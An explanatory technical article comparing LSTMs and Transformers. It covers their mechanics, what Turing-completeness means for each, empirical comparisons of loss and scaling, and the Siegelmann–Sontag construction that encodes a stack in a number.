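# Why Transformers Often Outperform LSTMs Although Both Are Turing-Complete

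## What are an LSTM and a Transformer, and what does Turing-complete mean?

Long short-term memory networks (LSTMs) and Transformers are neural networks for processing sequences, especially text. *Long Short-Term Memory* (Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, 1997) introduced the LSTM. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) still counted the LSTM among the state-of-the-art methods for language modelling and translation, but it introduced the Transformer, which has since replaced the LSTM in nearly all large language models. Theorists have proved both architectures Turing-complete, which means, roughly, that either could carry out any computation with the right settings and unlimited resources. The proofs therefore give no reason to prefer one to the other. *Learning Bounded Context-Free-Grammar via LSTM and the Transformer* (Shi, Gao and colleagues, 2021) notes that the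 Transformer often performs better in practice even though the two are equal in theory, and that the reason is "barely understood".

### The LSTM

A neural network is a large formula whose adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters, come from training on examples. It receives text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, or list of numbers. A recurrent network processes these vectors one at a time. At each step, it updates its hidden state, a fixed-size set of numbers that it carries from one token to the next.

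The LSTM is a recurrent network with a particular update rule. For the token vector $x_t$ at step $t$, Shi and colleagues write it as follows:

$$
\begin{aligned}
f_t &= \sigma(W_f h_{t-1} + U_f x_t + b_f) && \text{forget gate}\\
i_t &= \sigma(W_i h_{t-1} + U_i x_t + b_i) && \text{input gate}\\
o_t &= \sigma(W_o h_{t-1} + U_o x_t + b_o) && \text{output gate}\\
\tilde{c}_t &= \tanh(W_c h_{t-1} + U_c x_t + b_c) && \text{candidate}\\
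c_t &= f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot \tilde{c}_t && \text{cell state}\\
h_t &= o_t \odot \tanh(c_t) && \text{output}
\end{aligned}
$$

The $W$, $U$ and $b$ are weights. The function $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range 0 to 1, $\tanh$ squeezes it into the range −1 to 1, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry.

The cell state $c_t$ is the long-term memory. For each of its entries, the forget gate sets what fraction of the old value to keep, and the input gate sets how much of the candidate, the proposed new content, to add. The output gate sets how much of the memory appears in $h_t$, which feeds the prediction (or the next layer, if there are several) and all the gates at the next step. If an entry's forget gate stays very close to 1 and its input gate very close to 0, the entry keeps its value over many tokens. If both gates and the candidate stay near 1, the entry increases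 by about one per token, so it works as a counter.

The original LSTM had no forget gate, so its cell could add to its memory but had no direct way to clear it. Later researchers added the gate to let the network reset itself. Greff, Srivastava and colleagues (2015), in *LSTM*, compared the standard design with eight variants over 5,400 training runs and found that the forget gate and the $\tanh$ on the output were the design's most critical parts.

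An LSTM layer passes both $h_t$ and $c_t$ to the next step, so its full hidden state is the pair, although papers often use "hidden state" for $h_t$ alone. In a layer of width $d$, the pair contains $2d$ numbers, regardless of the text's length.

### The Transformer

A Transformer has no such running summary. Each token's vector gathers information directly from the vectors of other tokens, through an operation called attention. Multiplying a token's vector by three learned matrices gives a query, a key and a value. Roughly speaking, the query encodes what the token needs, the key what it can be found by, and the value what it has to pass on. With the queries, keys and values of all tokens stacked into matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$, Vaswani and colleagues define scaled dot-product attention as

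$$
\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V .
$$

To compute the output for the token at position $j$, attention takes the dot product of that token's query with every key. This gives one score per token, which is higher when the query and key point the same way. It then divides each score by $\sqrt{d_k}$, where $d_k$ is the number of entries in a key, because dot products of long vectors tend to be large. Large scores would put nearly all the weight on one token, which Vaswani and colleagues suspected would stall training. Next, the softmax raises $e$ to the power of each scaled score and divides by the total, so that the resulting weights are positive and add up to 1. The output is the average of the values with those weights. If three tokens have scaled scores of 2, 0 and 0, their weights are about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11, so the first token's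 value dominates the output.

A language model has to predict the next token, so during training it must not have access to that token. Causal masking blocks access by replacing every score for a later position with minus infinity before the softmax. Since $e^{-\infty} = 0$, later tokens get no weight. Researchers call a Transformer with this mask a decoder and one without it an encoder. In an encoder, every token can draw on every other.

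Attention on its own is blind to order, because a weighted average comes out the same however one shuffles the items in it. Vaswani and colleagues therefore added to each token's vector a second vector that depends only on its position, $pos$:

$$
PE_{(pos,\,2i)} = \sin\!\left(\frac{pos}{10000^{2i/d}}\right), \qquad PE_{(pos,\,2i+1)} = \cos\!\left(\frac{pos}{10000^{2i/d}}\right).
$$

Each pair of entries behaves like a clock hand with its own speed. The fastest completes a turn about every 6 tokens and the slowest about every 63,000. Other positional encodings exist, and causal masking alone provides some information about order, because later tokens can attend to more tokens than earlier ones can. *On the Computational Power of Transformers and its Implications in Sequence Modeling* (2020) proves that a masked Transformer with no positional encoding is still Turing-complete.

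A full layer runs several attention operations, or heads, in parallel and then applies a small feed-forward network to each token separately. The 2017 base model had six layers, vectors of 512 numbers, and eight heads per layer, with keys of 64 numbers each.

When a masked Transformer generates text, the keys and values of earlier tokens never change, because later tokens can't influence them. Software therefore computes them once and stores them in a key-value cache. With the dimensions of the 2017 base model, the cache holds 6 × 2 × 512 = 6,144 numbers for each token. A six-layer LSTM of the same width keeps only 6,144 numbers for the whole text, while the Transformer still has an entry for every earlier token when it reaches the last one.

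### Three tasks, three machines

Computer scientists describe a machine's power by the formal languages it can recognise. A formal language is a set of strings, and a machine recognises it if it accepts every string in the set and rejects every other string. The standard machines differ mostly in their memory.

The parity problem is to decide whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s. A finite automaton can solve it by tracking only whether the count so far is even or odd, and switching at every 1. Formally, a finite automaton consists of a finite set of states $Q$, an input alphabet $\Sigma$, a transition function $\delta$ that gives the next state for each state and symbol, a start state $q_0$, and a set $F$ of accepting states. For parity, $Q$ is {even, odd}, the start state is "even" and the only accepting state is "odd". On the string 11011001, the automaton passes through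 odd, even, even, odd, even, even, even, odd, and accepts. The languages that finite automata recognise are called the regular languages.

Trained networks can do much the same thing. In *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy*, Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2022) trained a simple recurrent network on parity and plotted its internal states. The points fell into four clusters, one for each combination of the running result and the latest symbol. The network had in effect learned a finite automaton with four states, although parity needs only two.

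Checking that brackets match is harder, because each closing bracket in a string like ([])[] has to match the most recent bracket still open. A machine must therefore keep track of all the open brackets in order. If they can nest to any depth, no finite number of states is enough. With two types of bracket, there are $2^n$ ways to open $n$ of them, and each needs a different ending. A machine with fewer than $2^n$ states will reach the same state after at least two of these openings, so it can't distinguish their endings.

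A pushdown automaton solves the problem with a stack, a memory of unlimited height with only the top entry accessible. Its transition function maps the current state, the input symbol and the top of the stack to a new state and a stack operation, which can push a symbol, pop one, or do neither. To check brackets, the automaton pushes each opening bracket and pops it when the matching closing bracket arrives. It rejects the input on a mismatch and accepts it if the stack is empty at the end. Pushdown automata recognise the context-free languages, whose nested structure resembles that of program code and, more loosely, of sentences.

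Limiting the nesting depth makes the bracket language regular again. Researchers write Dyck-$(k,m)$ for matched brackets of $k$ types nested at most $m$ deep. For two types and depth three, the stack has only 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 possible contents, so 15 states are enough. For ten types and depth 40, there are more than $10^{40}$ possible contents, but recording the current one takes only about 133 bits, far fewer than an LSTM of ordinary width holds. These bounded Dyck languages are useful for testing networks because a lack of memory cannot explain a failure on them.

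A general program may need to return to anything it wrote earlier. A stack does not allow this, because reaching a lower entry means discarding everything above it. A Turing machine has a finite set of states and an endless tape of cells, each holding one symbol. At each step, a head reads the symbol in one cell. A fixed table of rules uses that symbol and the current state to determine which symbol to write, which state comes next, and whether to move the head left, move it right or halt. Despite this simple design, nobody has found an algorithm that a Turing machine cannot run, and the Church–Turing thesis is the claim that none exists. Some Turing machines are universal, meaning they can imitate any other Turing machine when given its description and input, much as a computer can run any program loaded onto it.

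### What Turing-complete means

An architecture is Turing-complete if, for every Turing machine, some setting of the weights makes the network simulate it. The network must produce the same output as the machine if the machine halts, and must run forever without giving an answer if the machine never halts. A single setting is enough if it simulates a universal Turing machine.

Turing completeness requires unlimited memory and unlimited time, and no physical device has either. A device with $B$ bits of memory has at most $2^B$ configurations, so it is a finite automaton. People call laptops Turing-complete only because they ignore this memory limit. Likewise, an LSTM whose hidden state is 2,000 numbers of 16 bits each has at most $2^{32{,}000}$ states, whatever its weights.

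A proof that an LSTM is Turing-complete has to let the numbers in the network's state have unlimited digits, so that a finite list of them can store a Turing machine's unlimited tape. *On the Computational Power of Transformers and its Implications in Sequence Modeling* recounts that the first proofs for recurrent networks and for Transformers both assume arbitrary precision. *An Algebraic View of the Expressivity of Recurrent Language Models* (Nowak, Cotterell and Boumasmoud, 2026) points out that some theorists call recurrent networks Turing-complete and others call them equivalent to finite automata, and that both groups are right given the arithmetic they assume.

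Turing-completeness also requires unlimited computation time. An LSTM ordinarily makes one update per token, but a program can run for far longer than its input, so a Turing-complete LSTM must keep computing after the text ends. A Transformer gets extra time by writing intermediate tokens and rereading them. The survey *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* (2023) reports that Transformer decoders are Turing-complete if the number of these tokens is unlimited. The lecture notes *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) describe the generated text as a kind of sequential memory, so it plays the role of a Turing machine's tape. Delétang and colleagues call such Turing-completeness results impractical because they assume unbounded steps and arbitrary precision.

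### Expressivity, learnability and empirical capacity

Even with those allowances, Turing-completeness describes only expressivity, which is what an architecture can compute for some setting of its weights, whether or not training would find that setting. Learnability is whether ordinary training on a realistic amount of data does find it. Empirical capacity is what trained models of a given size do when tested. These three can differ widely, as they do for parity.

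*Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga, 2026) constructs a Transformer that computes parity for inputs of every length, using four layers, ordinary softmax attention and causal masking. It also proves that one layer is not enough. The proof uses average sensitivity, the number of input bits that would change the answer if flipped, averaged over all inputs. For parity on $n$ bits this is $n$, because flipping any bit changes whether the number of 1s is odd or even. In a one-layer Transformer, each attention head outputs ratios of linear functions of the bits, and the average sensitivity of anything computed from these ratios grows no faster than $\sqrt{n}$, up to logarithmic factors.

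Recurrent networks learn parity easily, but Transformers have difficulty learning it. In *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, Hahn and Rofin (2024) proved that the weights of a Transformer whose output depends on every input bit sit at isolated points, meaning that on long inputs, a tiny random change to the weights usually gives a different and much less sensitive function. Training changes the weights in small steps and rarely settles on such a point. Researchers are still studying this difficulty, and *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) starts from the premise that Transformers can express parity but have difficulty learning it.

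*Training Neural Networks as Recognizers of Formal Languages* (Butoi, Khalighinejad and colleagues, 2024) trained five-layer models of about 64,000 parameters on 10,000 strings of up to 40 symbols, then tested them on strings of up to 500. On parity, where guessing would score about 50%, the best of 40 Transformers scored 60% and the best of 40 LSTMs scored 100%.

Butoi and colleagues found that the LSTM usually beat the Transformer across 18 formal languages, including parity. Neither architecture was perfect on any language other than regular languages and Majority (whether a string has more 1s than 0s), which are far simpler than the hardest languages a Turing machine can recognize. A failed training run does not prove that no suitable weights exist, as Delétang and colleagues say of their own similar experiments. But the results make the Transformer's success on ordinary text more puzzling,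 and Butoi and colleagues leave open why it does so much better there than on formal languages.

### What "the same size" can mean

A fair comparison needs models of the same size, and there is more than one way to measure size. The table gives approximate counts, omitting minor terms, for one layer of width $d$ that reads $n$ tokens. The counts follow from the weight matrix shapes in Greff and colleagues and in Vaswani and colleagues.

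| | LSTM layer | Transformer layer (masked) |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | $8d^2$ | $12d^2$ |
| Multiplications to read the text | $8nd^2$ | $12nd^2 + n^2d$ |
| Numbers carried forward | $2d$ | $2nd$ |

At a width of 512, the LSTM layer has 2.1 million parameters and the Transformer layer has 3.1 million. Processing a text of 1,000 tokens takes 2.1 billion multiplications in the LSTM layer and 3.7 billion in the Transformer layer, which is the same order of magnitude. But the Transformer layer holds 1,024,000 numbers in memory, 1,000 times as many as the LSTM layer's 1,024.

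Widening the LSTM is an expensive way to close that gap, because parameters and state size grow at different rates. Doubling the width doubles the hidden state but quadruples the weights. To carry 1,024,000 numbers in one layer, an LSTM would need a width of 512,000 and some two trillion weights. (State size proper also depends on how many bits each number has, but at equal precision the ratio is the same.)

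To compare the two models, Butoi and colleagues matched the number of parameters, while Shi and colleagues matched the width of the vectors. Shi and colleagues chose a width that gave at least one dimension to every automaton state and to every possible symbol at every level of the stack. That gives both models enough room for the task at each token, but the Transformer also has its cache.

Vaswani and colleagues reported that their large Transformer and GNMT, an earlier Google system built from LSTM layers, each took about $2.3 \times 10^{19}$ arithmetic operations to train for English-to-German translation. The Transformer scored 28.4 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, and GNMT scored 24.6.

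Which architecture is more expressive in theory can depend on whether model size is limited relative to the length of the text. *Separations in the Representational Capabilities of Transformers and Recurrent Architectures* (2024) notes that recurrent models can express every regular language, while Transformers of limited precision, under standard conjectures, cannot express some tasks that involve tracking a changing state. But when models must stay small relative to the length of the text, Transformers can represent a variety of practically relevant tasks that recurrent models of similar size cannot. Giving the two equal memory would therefore require either shortening the text that the Transformer can draw on or giving the recurrent network a far larger state.

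## How large is the Transformer's advantage on language, and where does it appear?

Transformers usually predict and translate ordinary text better than LSTMs, although Butoi and colleagues found that the LSTM did better on most formal languages. The size of the Transformer's advantage depends on the task, the length of the text, and what researchers hold equal between the two models.

Most of the comparisons below use loss or perplexity. A language model gives every possible next token a probability. On a text of $N$ tokens $w_1, \dots, w_N$, its loss $L$ and perplexity are

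$$
L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \ln p(w_t \mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1}), \qquad \text{perplexity} = e^{L}.
$$

Lower is better for both. A perplexity of 20 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. Perplexities per token are comparable only between models that split text into tokens the same way.

### Translation in 2017 and 2018

Vaswani and colleagues compared the Transformer's translation scores with those of published systems. In the table, GNMT is Google's LSTM system, and ConvS2S is a convolutional network, which combines each token with a window of its neighbours. An ensemble pools the predictions of several trained models. Computation is measured in arithmetic operations.

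| System | BLEU, English–German | Training cost | BLEU, English–French | Training cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNMT | 24.6 | $2.3 \times 10^{19}$ | 39.9 | $1.4 \times 10^{20}$ |
| GNMT ensemble | 26.3 | $1.8 \times 10^{20}$ | 41.2 | $1.1 \times 10^{21}$ |
| ConvS2S | 25.2 | $9.6 \times 10^{18}$ | 40.5 | $1.5 \times 10^{20}$ |
| Transformer, base | 27.3 | $3.3 \times 10^{18}$ | 38.1 | $3.3 \times 10^{18}$ |
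| Transformer, big | 28.4 | $2.3 \times 10^{19}$ | 41.8 | $2.3 \times 10^{19}$ |

On English to German, the base Transformer beat even the GNMT ensemble, with about one fifty-fifth of the training compute. The results were closer on English to French, where the training set had 36 million sentence pairs instead of 4.5 million. The base model scored below GNMT there. Using a sixth of the compute, the big model beat a single GNMT model by 1.9 points, half its margin on German.

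GNMT already used attention, so these results do not show the effect of adding it. GNMT's decoder, which writes the translation, attended to its encoder, which reads the source sentence. The Transformer removed the LSTM layers and also used attention within the encoder and within the decoder.

The training recipes differed too. Chen, Firat and colleagues (*The Best of Both Worlds*, 2018) added several of the Transformer's techniques to an LSTM translation system called RNMT+, including multi-head attention and label smoothing (training towards slightly softened targets). RNMT+ outscored the Transformer on both language pairs tested. So an LSTM with attention and a modern training recipe could match the Transformer at translating single sentences, and the 2017 margin overstates how much the change of architecture helped.

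### The LSTM in the first GPT paper

Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues (2018) introduced the first GPT model in *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*. They trained a 12-layer Transformer to predict the next token in more than 7,000 unpublished books, then trained it further on labelled language tasks. To test the architecture's contribution, they repeated the procedure with a single-layer LSTM of 2,048 units, and the average score over eight tasks fell from 74.7 to 69.1.

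The drop from the Transformer to the LSTM varied widely by task. The score fell from 45.4 to 30.3 on judging whether a sentence is grammatical, and from 81.8 to 73.7 on judging whether one sentence follows from another (the MultiNLI dataset). Sentiment classification barely changed, at 91.3 for the Transformer and 90.5 for the LSTM. On one paraphrase dataset, the LSTM scored higher, with 83.2 against the Transformer's 82.3.

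The inputs in these tasks are mostly a sentence or two, so the LSTM's deficit did not depend on long texts. But the models differed greatly in size and depth. The Transformer's twelve layers held about 85 million weights in total, while the LSTM's single layer held between 23 and 34 million, depending on the width of its input. The 5.6-point gap therefore combines the effects of architecture, size and depth. It is also smaller than the effect of pre-training, since a Transformer trained only on the labelled tasks averaged 59.9, well below the pre-trained LSTM.

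### Early and late tokens

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) compared Transformers and LSTMs with equal numbers of parameters, not counting the tables that turn tokens into vectors. The LSTMs had one, two or four layers. Both architectures trained on the same 23 billion tokens from web pages linked on Reddit, in windows of 1,024 tokens, and the Transformers reached a lower average loss.

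Kaplan and colleagues then broke the loss down by a token's position in the window. The LSTMs did as well as the Transformers on early tokens but stopped improving after fewer than 100, while the Transformers kept improving through the whole window. More than 90% of the tokens in a 1,024-token window come after the first 100, so the average loss mostly reflects positions where the Transformers lead. On texts of 100 tokens, the same models would have had roughly equal loss.

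For a Transformer of fixed size, the loss on a token falls approximately as a power of the token's position in the context. Larger models have larger exponents, so they benefit more from additional context. Kaplan and colleagues also observed that their Transformers learned short-range patterns before long-range ones, so a short training run may understate the Transformer's advantage.

Equal parameters do not mean equal memory, of course: the Transformers still had their growing key-value cache.

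### What an LSTM keeps from distant text

In *Sharp Nearby, Fuzzy Far Away*, Khandelwal, He and colleagues (2018) studied what information an LSTM language model uses from earlier text. They trained a three-layer LSTM with 1,150 units per layer on two small datasets, Penn Treebank (newspaper articles) and WikiText-2 (Wikipedia articles). Then they altered the earlier text at test time and measured how much worse the predictions became.

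With all but the most recent tokens deleted, the model needed about 150 tokens of news or 250 of Wikipedia to come within 1% of its perplexity with unlimited history. Changing the model's size, its dropout (randomly switching off units during training) or the number of steps over which training passed error signals back did not change this range. The range is longer than the one Kaplan and colleagues found, but the two studies used different data and measures. Both ranges are far shorter than a typical document.

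Within that range, the LSTM used near and distant text differently. Shuffling all the words more than 50 tokens back barely affected its predictions, but replacing those words with random ones made them worse. The model therefore still used which distant words had occurred, but not their order. Khandelwal and colleagues describe this as a rough sense of the topic.

They also tested whether the LSTM could repeat a word it had met earlier:

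- For words that had occurred within the last 50 tokens, deleting just those occurrences raised perplexity by almost 9%, while deleting all the distant text raised it by about 3.5%. The model was copying.
- For words that had occurred only further back, deleting just those occurrences raised perplexity by 2%, while deleting all the distant text raised it by 12%. The model was guessing from the topic.

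One remedy already existed. A neural cache stores the LSTM's output $h_i$ at every earlier step alongside the word $w_i$, and gives each candidate word $w$ an additional probability

$$
P_{\text{cache}}(w) \propto \sum_{i=1}^{t-1} \mathbb{1}[w_i = w]\, \exp(\theta\, h_i^{\top} h_t),
$$

where $\mathbb{1}[w_i = w]$ is 1 if the stored word is $w$ and 0 otherwise, and $\theta$ controls how sharply the cache favours the best match. This is close to an attention head, with the current output as the query, the stored outputs as keys and the stored words as values. On WikiText-2, removing the cache raised perplexity by 53% for words available only in distant text and by 32% for words available nearby. On Penn Treebank, the figures were 28% and 22%. The cache made predictions worse for words that had not occurred before. Still, it helped most where the LSTM was weakest, and it did so by giving the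 LSTM a growing store to search.

Transformers are also somewhat insensitive to distant word order, so part of this pattern comes from language itself. *Multi-scale Transformer Language Models* (2020) reports that shuffling the first 256 of 512 tokens hardly changed a trained Transformer's predictions more than 50 tokens past the shuffled part.

Long context also helps models predict some words much more than others. *Black-box language model explanation by context length probing* (2022) reports that the average loss of GPT-J, a large public Transformer, levelled off between 16 and 64 tokens of context. Proper nouns, however, were the hardest words to predict with little context, became easier than common nouns at 162 tokens, and kept getting easier after that. A name is hard to guess from grammar or topic, but easy to repeat if the model can find it earlier in the text.

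### Associative recall

Associative recall means finding what went with a cue earlier in the text and repeating it. Suppose an article introduces an engineer named Aksel Brunvoll and mentions "Aksel" again 300 words later. To predict "Brunvoll", a model has to find the earlier "Aksel" and look at what followed it. If the name never occurred in the training data, the model cannot have stored the answer in its weights during training.

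*Zoology* (2023) measures how much this skill matters, but it compares attention with gated convolutions, not LSTMs. A gated convolution mixes tokens using filters that are the same for every text, then multiplies the result by gates that depend on the text. The models had 70 to 360 million parameters and trained on 10 billion tokens of the Pile, a public collection of text.

Ordinary text isn't labelled to show which predictions need associative recall, so the researchers used tokens that complete a pair of tokens already seen in the same text as a proxy. These tokens accounted for 82% of the average perplexity gap between attention and gated convolutions. The gap was largest for pairs that were rare in training, and there was no gap on tokens that did not complete a repeated pair. The result was surprising because earlier work had shown gated convolutions solving a synthetic version of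 associative recall perfectly.

The 82% comes from an experiment on gated convolutions, so it may not hold for LSTMs, which update their memory differently and may have other weaknesses, or fewer. The copying tests of Khandelwal and colleagues suggest that recall is a large part of the LSTM's problem too, but they don't establish what share of the gap it explains.

### How much was tuning?

LSTMs have often done better when researchers tuned or redesigned them carefully. Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017), in *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, found that well-tuned standard LSTMs beat several newer recurrent designs whose published results had looked better. Melis, Kočiský and Blunsom (2019) proposed the *Mogrifier LSTM*, in which the input and the previous output adjust each other before the usual update. It closed much of the gap to Transformers on enwik8, a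 benchmark made from Wikipedia text. In *Single Headed Attention RNN* (2019), Merity came close to strong Transformers on the same benchmark with an LSTM that had a single attention head and was trained on one GPU.

These results show that some published gaps reflected neglected baselines. But they come from small datasets, where a model sees the same text many times and good results depend largely on preventing it from memorising. The same methods can worsen results on larger datasets. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) started from the 2017 recipe of Melis and colleagues and tried it on C4, a large collection of web text. A small LSTM reached a loss of 6.5 with the recommended dropout and 5.9 without it. Merity's model also kept a form of attention, so it does not show that a plain LSTM can do without attention.

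### The gap grows with compute

Gundlach and colleagues provide the most useful recent comparison with a plain LSTM. They trained one-layer LSTMs of 1.6 to 20.5 million parameters and Transformers of 1.6 to 29 million, using the same procedure to tune the learning rate of each family. (Two-layer LSTMs did worse.) For each architecture, they took the lowest loss $L$ reached with each amount of training compute $C$, and fitted the curve

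$$
L - 1.9 = A\,C^{-\alpha}.
$$

The 1.9 is the estimated minimum loss for any model, which is above zero because text is never fully predictable. The exponent $\alpha$ was 0.093 for the Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, so the Transformer gained more from every increase in compute.

Those exponents determine how the gap grows. Let $C_L$ and $C_T$ be the compute that the LSTM and the Transformer need for the same loss. Setting the two curves equal gives

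$$
\frac{C_L}{C_T} \propto C_L^{\,1 - 0.067/0.093} \approx C_L^{\,0.28}.
$$

Each tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute multiplies the Transformer's advantage by about 1.9. To reach a loss of 5.3, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer, and to reach 4.4 it needed 29 times as much. The fitted curves give a ratio of about 77 at 2017 training budgets. For 2023 budgets, Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate a ratio of 352, even for a Transformer with older components and a less efficient balance between model size and data.

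Later refinements to the Transformer do not explain the difference in slope. When Gundlach and colleagues went back to an early style of activation function, normalisation, positional encoding and learning-rate schedule, the Transformer's exponent fell only from 0.093 to 0.089.

The large ratios deserve caution. Losses of 5.3 and 4.4 correspond to perplexities of about 200 and 81, so these are very weak language models. 2023 compute budgets are also far outside the range of the experiments. Gundlach and colleagues estimated a 3,360-fold total gain from all the innovations they studied, but the estimate ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold when they changed the difference between the exponents by 25% in either direction. They also acknowledge that a thorough search at every size might find settings under which LSTMs scale better.

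The gap is also puzzling because Gundlach and colleagues trained on sequences of only 128 tokens, not much longer than the stretch over which Kaplan and colleagues found that the two architectures performed equally well. One possible reason is that the LSTM's training passed error signals back through only 32 steps, so it did little to teach the model directly to retain information for longer. Another is that LSTMs may need more training to match Transformers on short texts. Gundlach and colleagues used 40 tokens per parameter, while the standard run of Kaplan and colleagues used about 130 billion tokens regardless of model size.

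### A result that points the other way

In *The Languini Kitchen*, Stanić, Ashley and colleagues (2023) found a recurrent model that improved faster than a Transformer. They trained both on books and compared them at equal training times, from 6 to 96 hours, on the same graphics processor. An ordinary LSTM was too slow to include, so they removed the connections from the previous output to the gates and the candidate. The resulting "quasi-LSTM" is a linear RNN, which can be trained partly in parallel.

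The Transformer did better than the quasi-LSTM at every budget tested. Its perplexity, measured per byte of text, fell from 2.262 to 2.032, while the quasi-LSTM's fell from 2.518 to 2.215. Because the quasi-LSTM's perplexity fell faster as the budget grew, Stanić and colleagues calculated that it would overtake the Transformer at roughly 50,000 hours.

That is about 500 times their largest budget, and when the curves cross depends heavily on the type of curve. Their fitted values correspond to straight lines against the logarithm of time, whereas power laws through each model's first and last results would cross only after more than eight million hours. Stanić and colleagues also write that the quasi-LSTM wins per arithmetic operation beyond about $2 \times 10^{18}$ operations, but their longest runs do not support this. The quasi-LSTM reached 2.215 with $2.4 \times 10^{18}$ operations, while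 the Transformer had already reached 2.197 with $1.5 \times 10^{18}$.

The experiment is still a reason not to assume that the exponents Gundlach and colleagues reported apply to all recurrent models. Changing the recurrent design may change the slope, and *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025) examines this possibility for a thoroughly redesigned LSTM.

### What an explanation has to account for

In experiments by Kaplan and colleagues, LSTMs kept up with Transformers on tokens early in a text but fell behind on later ones. LSTMs also have trouble repeating words from far back. These findings fit a shortage of memory better than a general weakness at modelling language, which would make LSTMs trail on every token.

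Limited memory alone does not obviously explain the results of Gundlach and colleagues, however. Their larger LSTMs had larger hidden states, while the text stayed at 128 tokens, so a lack of memory should have mattered less as the models grew. Instead, the gap between LSTMs and Transformers widened. The explanation also cannot be that Transformers learn everything better, because LSTMs learn parity and Transformers usually do not.

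## How are the two architectures proved Turing-complete?

Each proof constructs a network that imitates a Turing machine step by step, but the two networks represent the tape differently. The recurrent network stores it in the digits of two numbers in its hidden state. The Transformer works out the symbol under the head from a record of everything the machine has done so far, without storing the tape itself. The recurrent network therefore needs more digits as the tape grows, while the Transformer needs only enough digits to count the steps.

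### A stack inside a number

Siegelmann and Sontag (1992), in *On The Computational Power Of Neural Nets*, proved that recurrent networks can simulate every Turing machine. Their network is simpler than an LSTM and has no gates. At each step, every unit (one entry of the hidden state) takes a weighted sum of all the units' previous values, adds the input and a constant, and clips the result to the range 0 to 1:

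$$
\mathrm{clip}(z) = \begin{cases} 0 & z < 0\\ z & 0 \le z \le 1\\ 1 & z > 1. \end{cases}
$$

To fit a tape into the values of these units, Siegelmann and Sontag start with a stack of bits $b_1, b_2, \dots, b_k$, with $b_1$ on top, and encode it as

$$
q = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{2b_i + 1}{4^i}.
$$

In base 4, this writes the digit 1 for each 0 on the stack and the digit 3 for each 1. An empty stack is $q = 0$. The stack operations then need only multiplication by constants, addition and clipping:

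$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{push } b:&\quad q \leftarrow \tfrac{q}{4} + \tfrac{2b+1}{4}\\
\text{read the top}:&\quad \mathrm{top} = \mathrm{clip}(4q - 2)\\
\text{pop}:&\quad q \leftarrow 4q - 2\,\mathrm{top} - 1\\
\text{test for content}:&\quad \mathrm{clip}(4q) = 1 \text{ unless the stack is empty}
\end{aligned}
$$

For example, pushing 1, 0 and 1 onto an empty stack and then popping once gives these values:

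| Operation | $q$ | $q$ in base 4 |
|---|---|---|
| start | 0 | 0 |
| push 1 | 3/4 | 0.3 |
| push 0 | 7/16 | 0.13 |
| push 1 | 55/64 | 0.313 |
| pop | 7/16 | 0.13 |

Before the pop, $4q - 2$ is 23/16, which clips to 1, so the top bit is 1. The pop computes 55/16 − 2 − 1 = 7/16, which is the value the stack had before the last push.

In the base-4 code, every stack with a 0 on top lies between 1/4 and 1/2, and every stack with a 1 on top lies between 3/4 and 1. The line $4q - 2$ climbs from 0 to 1 between 1/2 and 3/4, where no stack falls, so clipping it to the range from 0 to 1 gives the top digit. Ordinary binary would not work because it has no such gap. Binary numbers like 0.1000 and 0.0111 have different first digits but get arbitrarily close as the pattern is extended, and a clipped line is continuous, so it can't jump from 0 to 1 between them.

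### From two stacks to a Turing machine

Two stacks can represent the tape. One holds the cells to the left of the head, with the nearest cell on top. The other holds the current cell on top, followed by the cells to its right. Suppose the tape contains 1011 and the head is on the third cell. The left stack then has a 0 on top of a 1, which is encoded as 7/16, and the right stack has a 1 on top of a 1, which is encoded as 15/16. If the machine writes 0 and moves right, the network pops the right stack, leaving 3/4, and pushes a 0 onto the left one, giving 23/64.

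Further units record the machine's state, with one unit switched on at a time. The difficulty is making the stacks obey the state. The network should pop a stack only if, say, the machine is in state 5 and reads a 1, which seems to require multiplying the stack's value by a control bit. A network of weighted sums can't multiply two of its own values. An earlier design by Jordan Pollack had built products in, and Pollack conjectured that they were necessary. Siegelmann and Sontag found that clipping can do the job. For a control bit $g$ that is 0 or 1 and a number $q$ between 0 and 1,

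$$
g\,q = \mathrm{clip}(q + g - 1).
$$

If $g$ is 1, the result is $q$. If $g$ is 0, $q - 1$ is at most 0, so clipping makes the result 0. The network computes four candidate values for each stack (unchanged, 0 pushed, 1 pushed, popped), uses this method to set all but the correct one to 0, and adds them up.

The network takes four updates to simulate one step of the Turing machine, and a small counter keeps it from using unfinished results in between. If the Turing machine runs for $T$ steps on an input of $n$ bits, the network therefore takes $4T$ updates plus a number proportional to $n$. A year earlier, *Turing computability with neural nets* (Siegelmann and Sontag, 1991) had used a unary code, in which a number $N$ takes $N$ marks, and that network slowed down exponentially.

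A single network with 1,058 units can simulate a universal Turing machine. Siegelmann and Sontag needed 12 units for each of 84 control states, plus 50 more, and called the estimate very conservative. Later constructions need as few as 25 units. Network size is therefore not an obstacle, since an ordinary LSTM layer has more than 25 units.

The choice of activation function matters more. If a hard threshold replaces the clipped line, every unit is always 0 or 1, and the network is only a finite automaton. The sloping part of the line allows a unit to store a tape as a value between 0 and 1.

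### What the digits cost

Each base-4 digit takes two bits. A 32-bit floating-point number has 24 bits of precision, so it can hold a stack of 12 symbols. If a thirteenth is added, rounding destroys the symbol at the bottom and may corrupt the ones above it. Two full stacks therefore give the simulated machine a tape of 24 cells.

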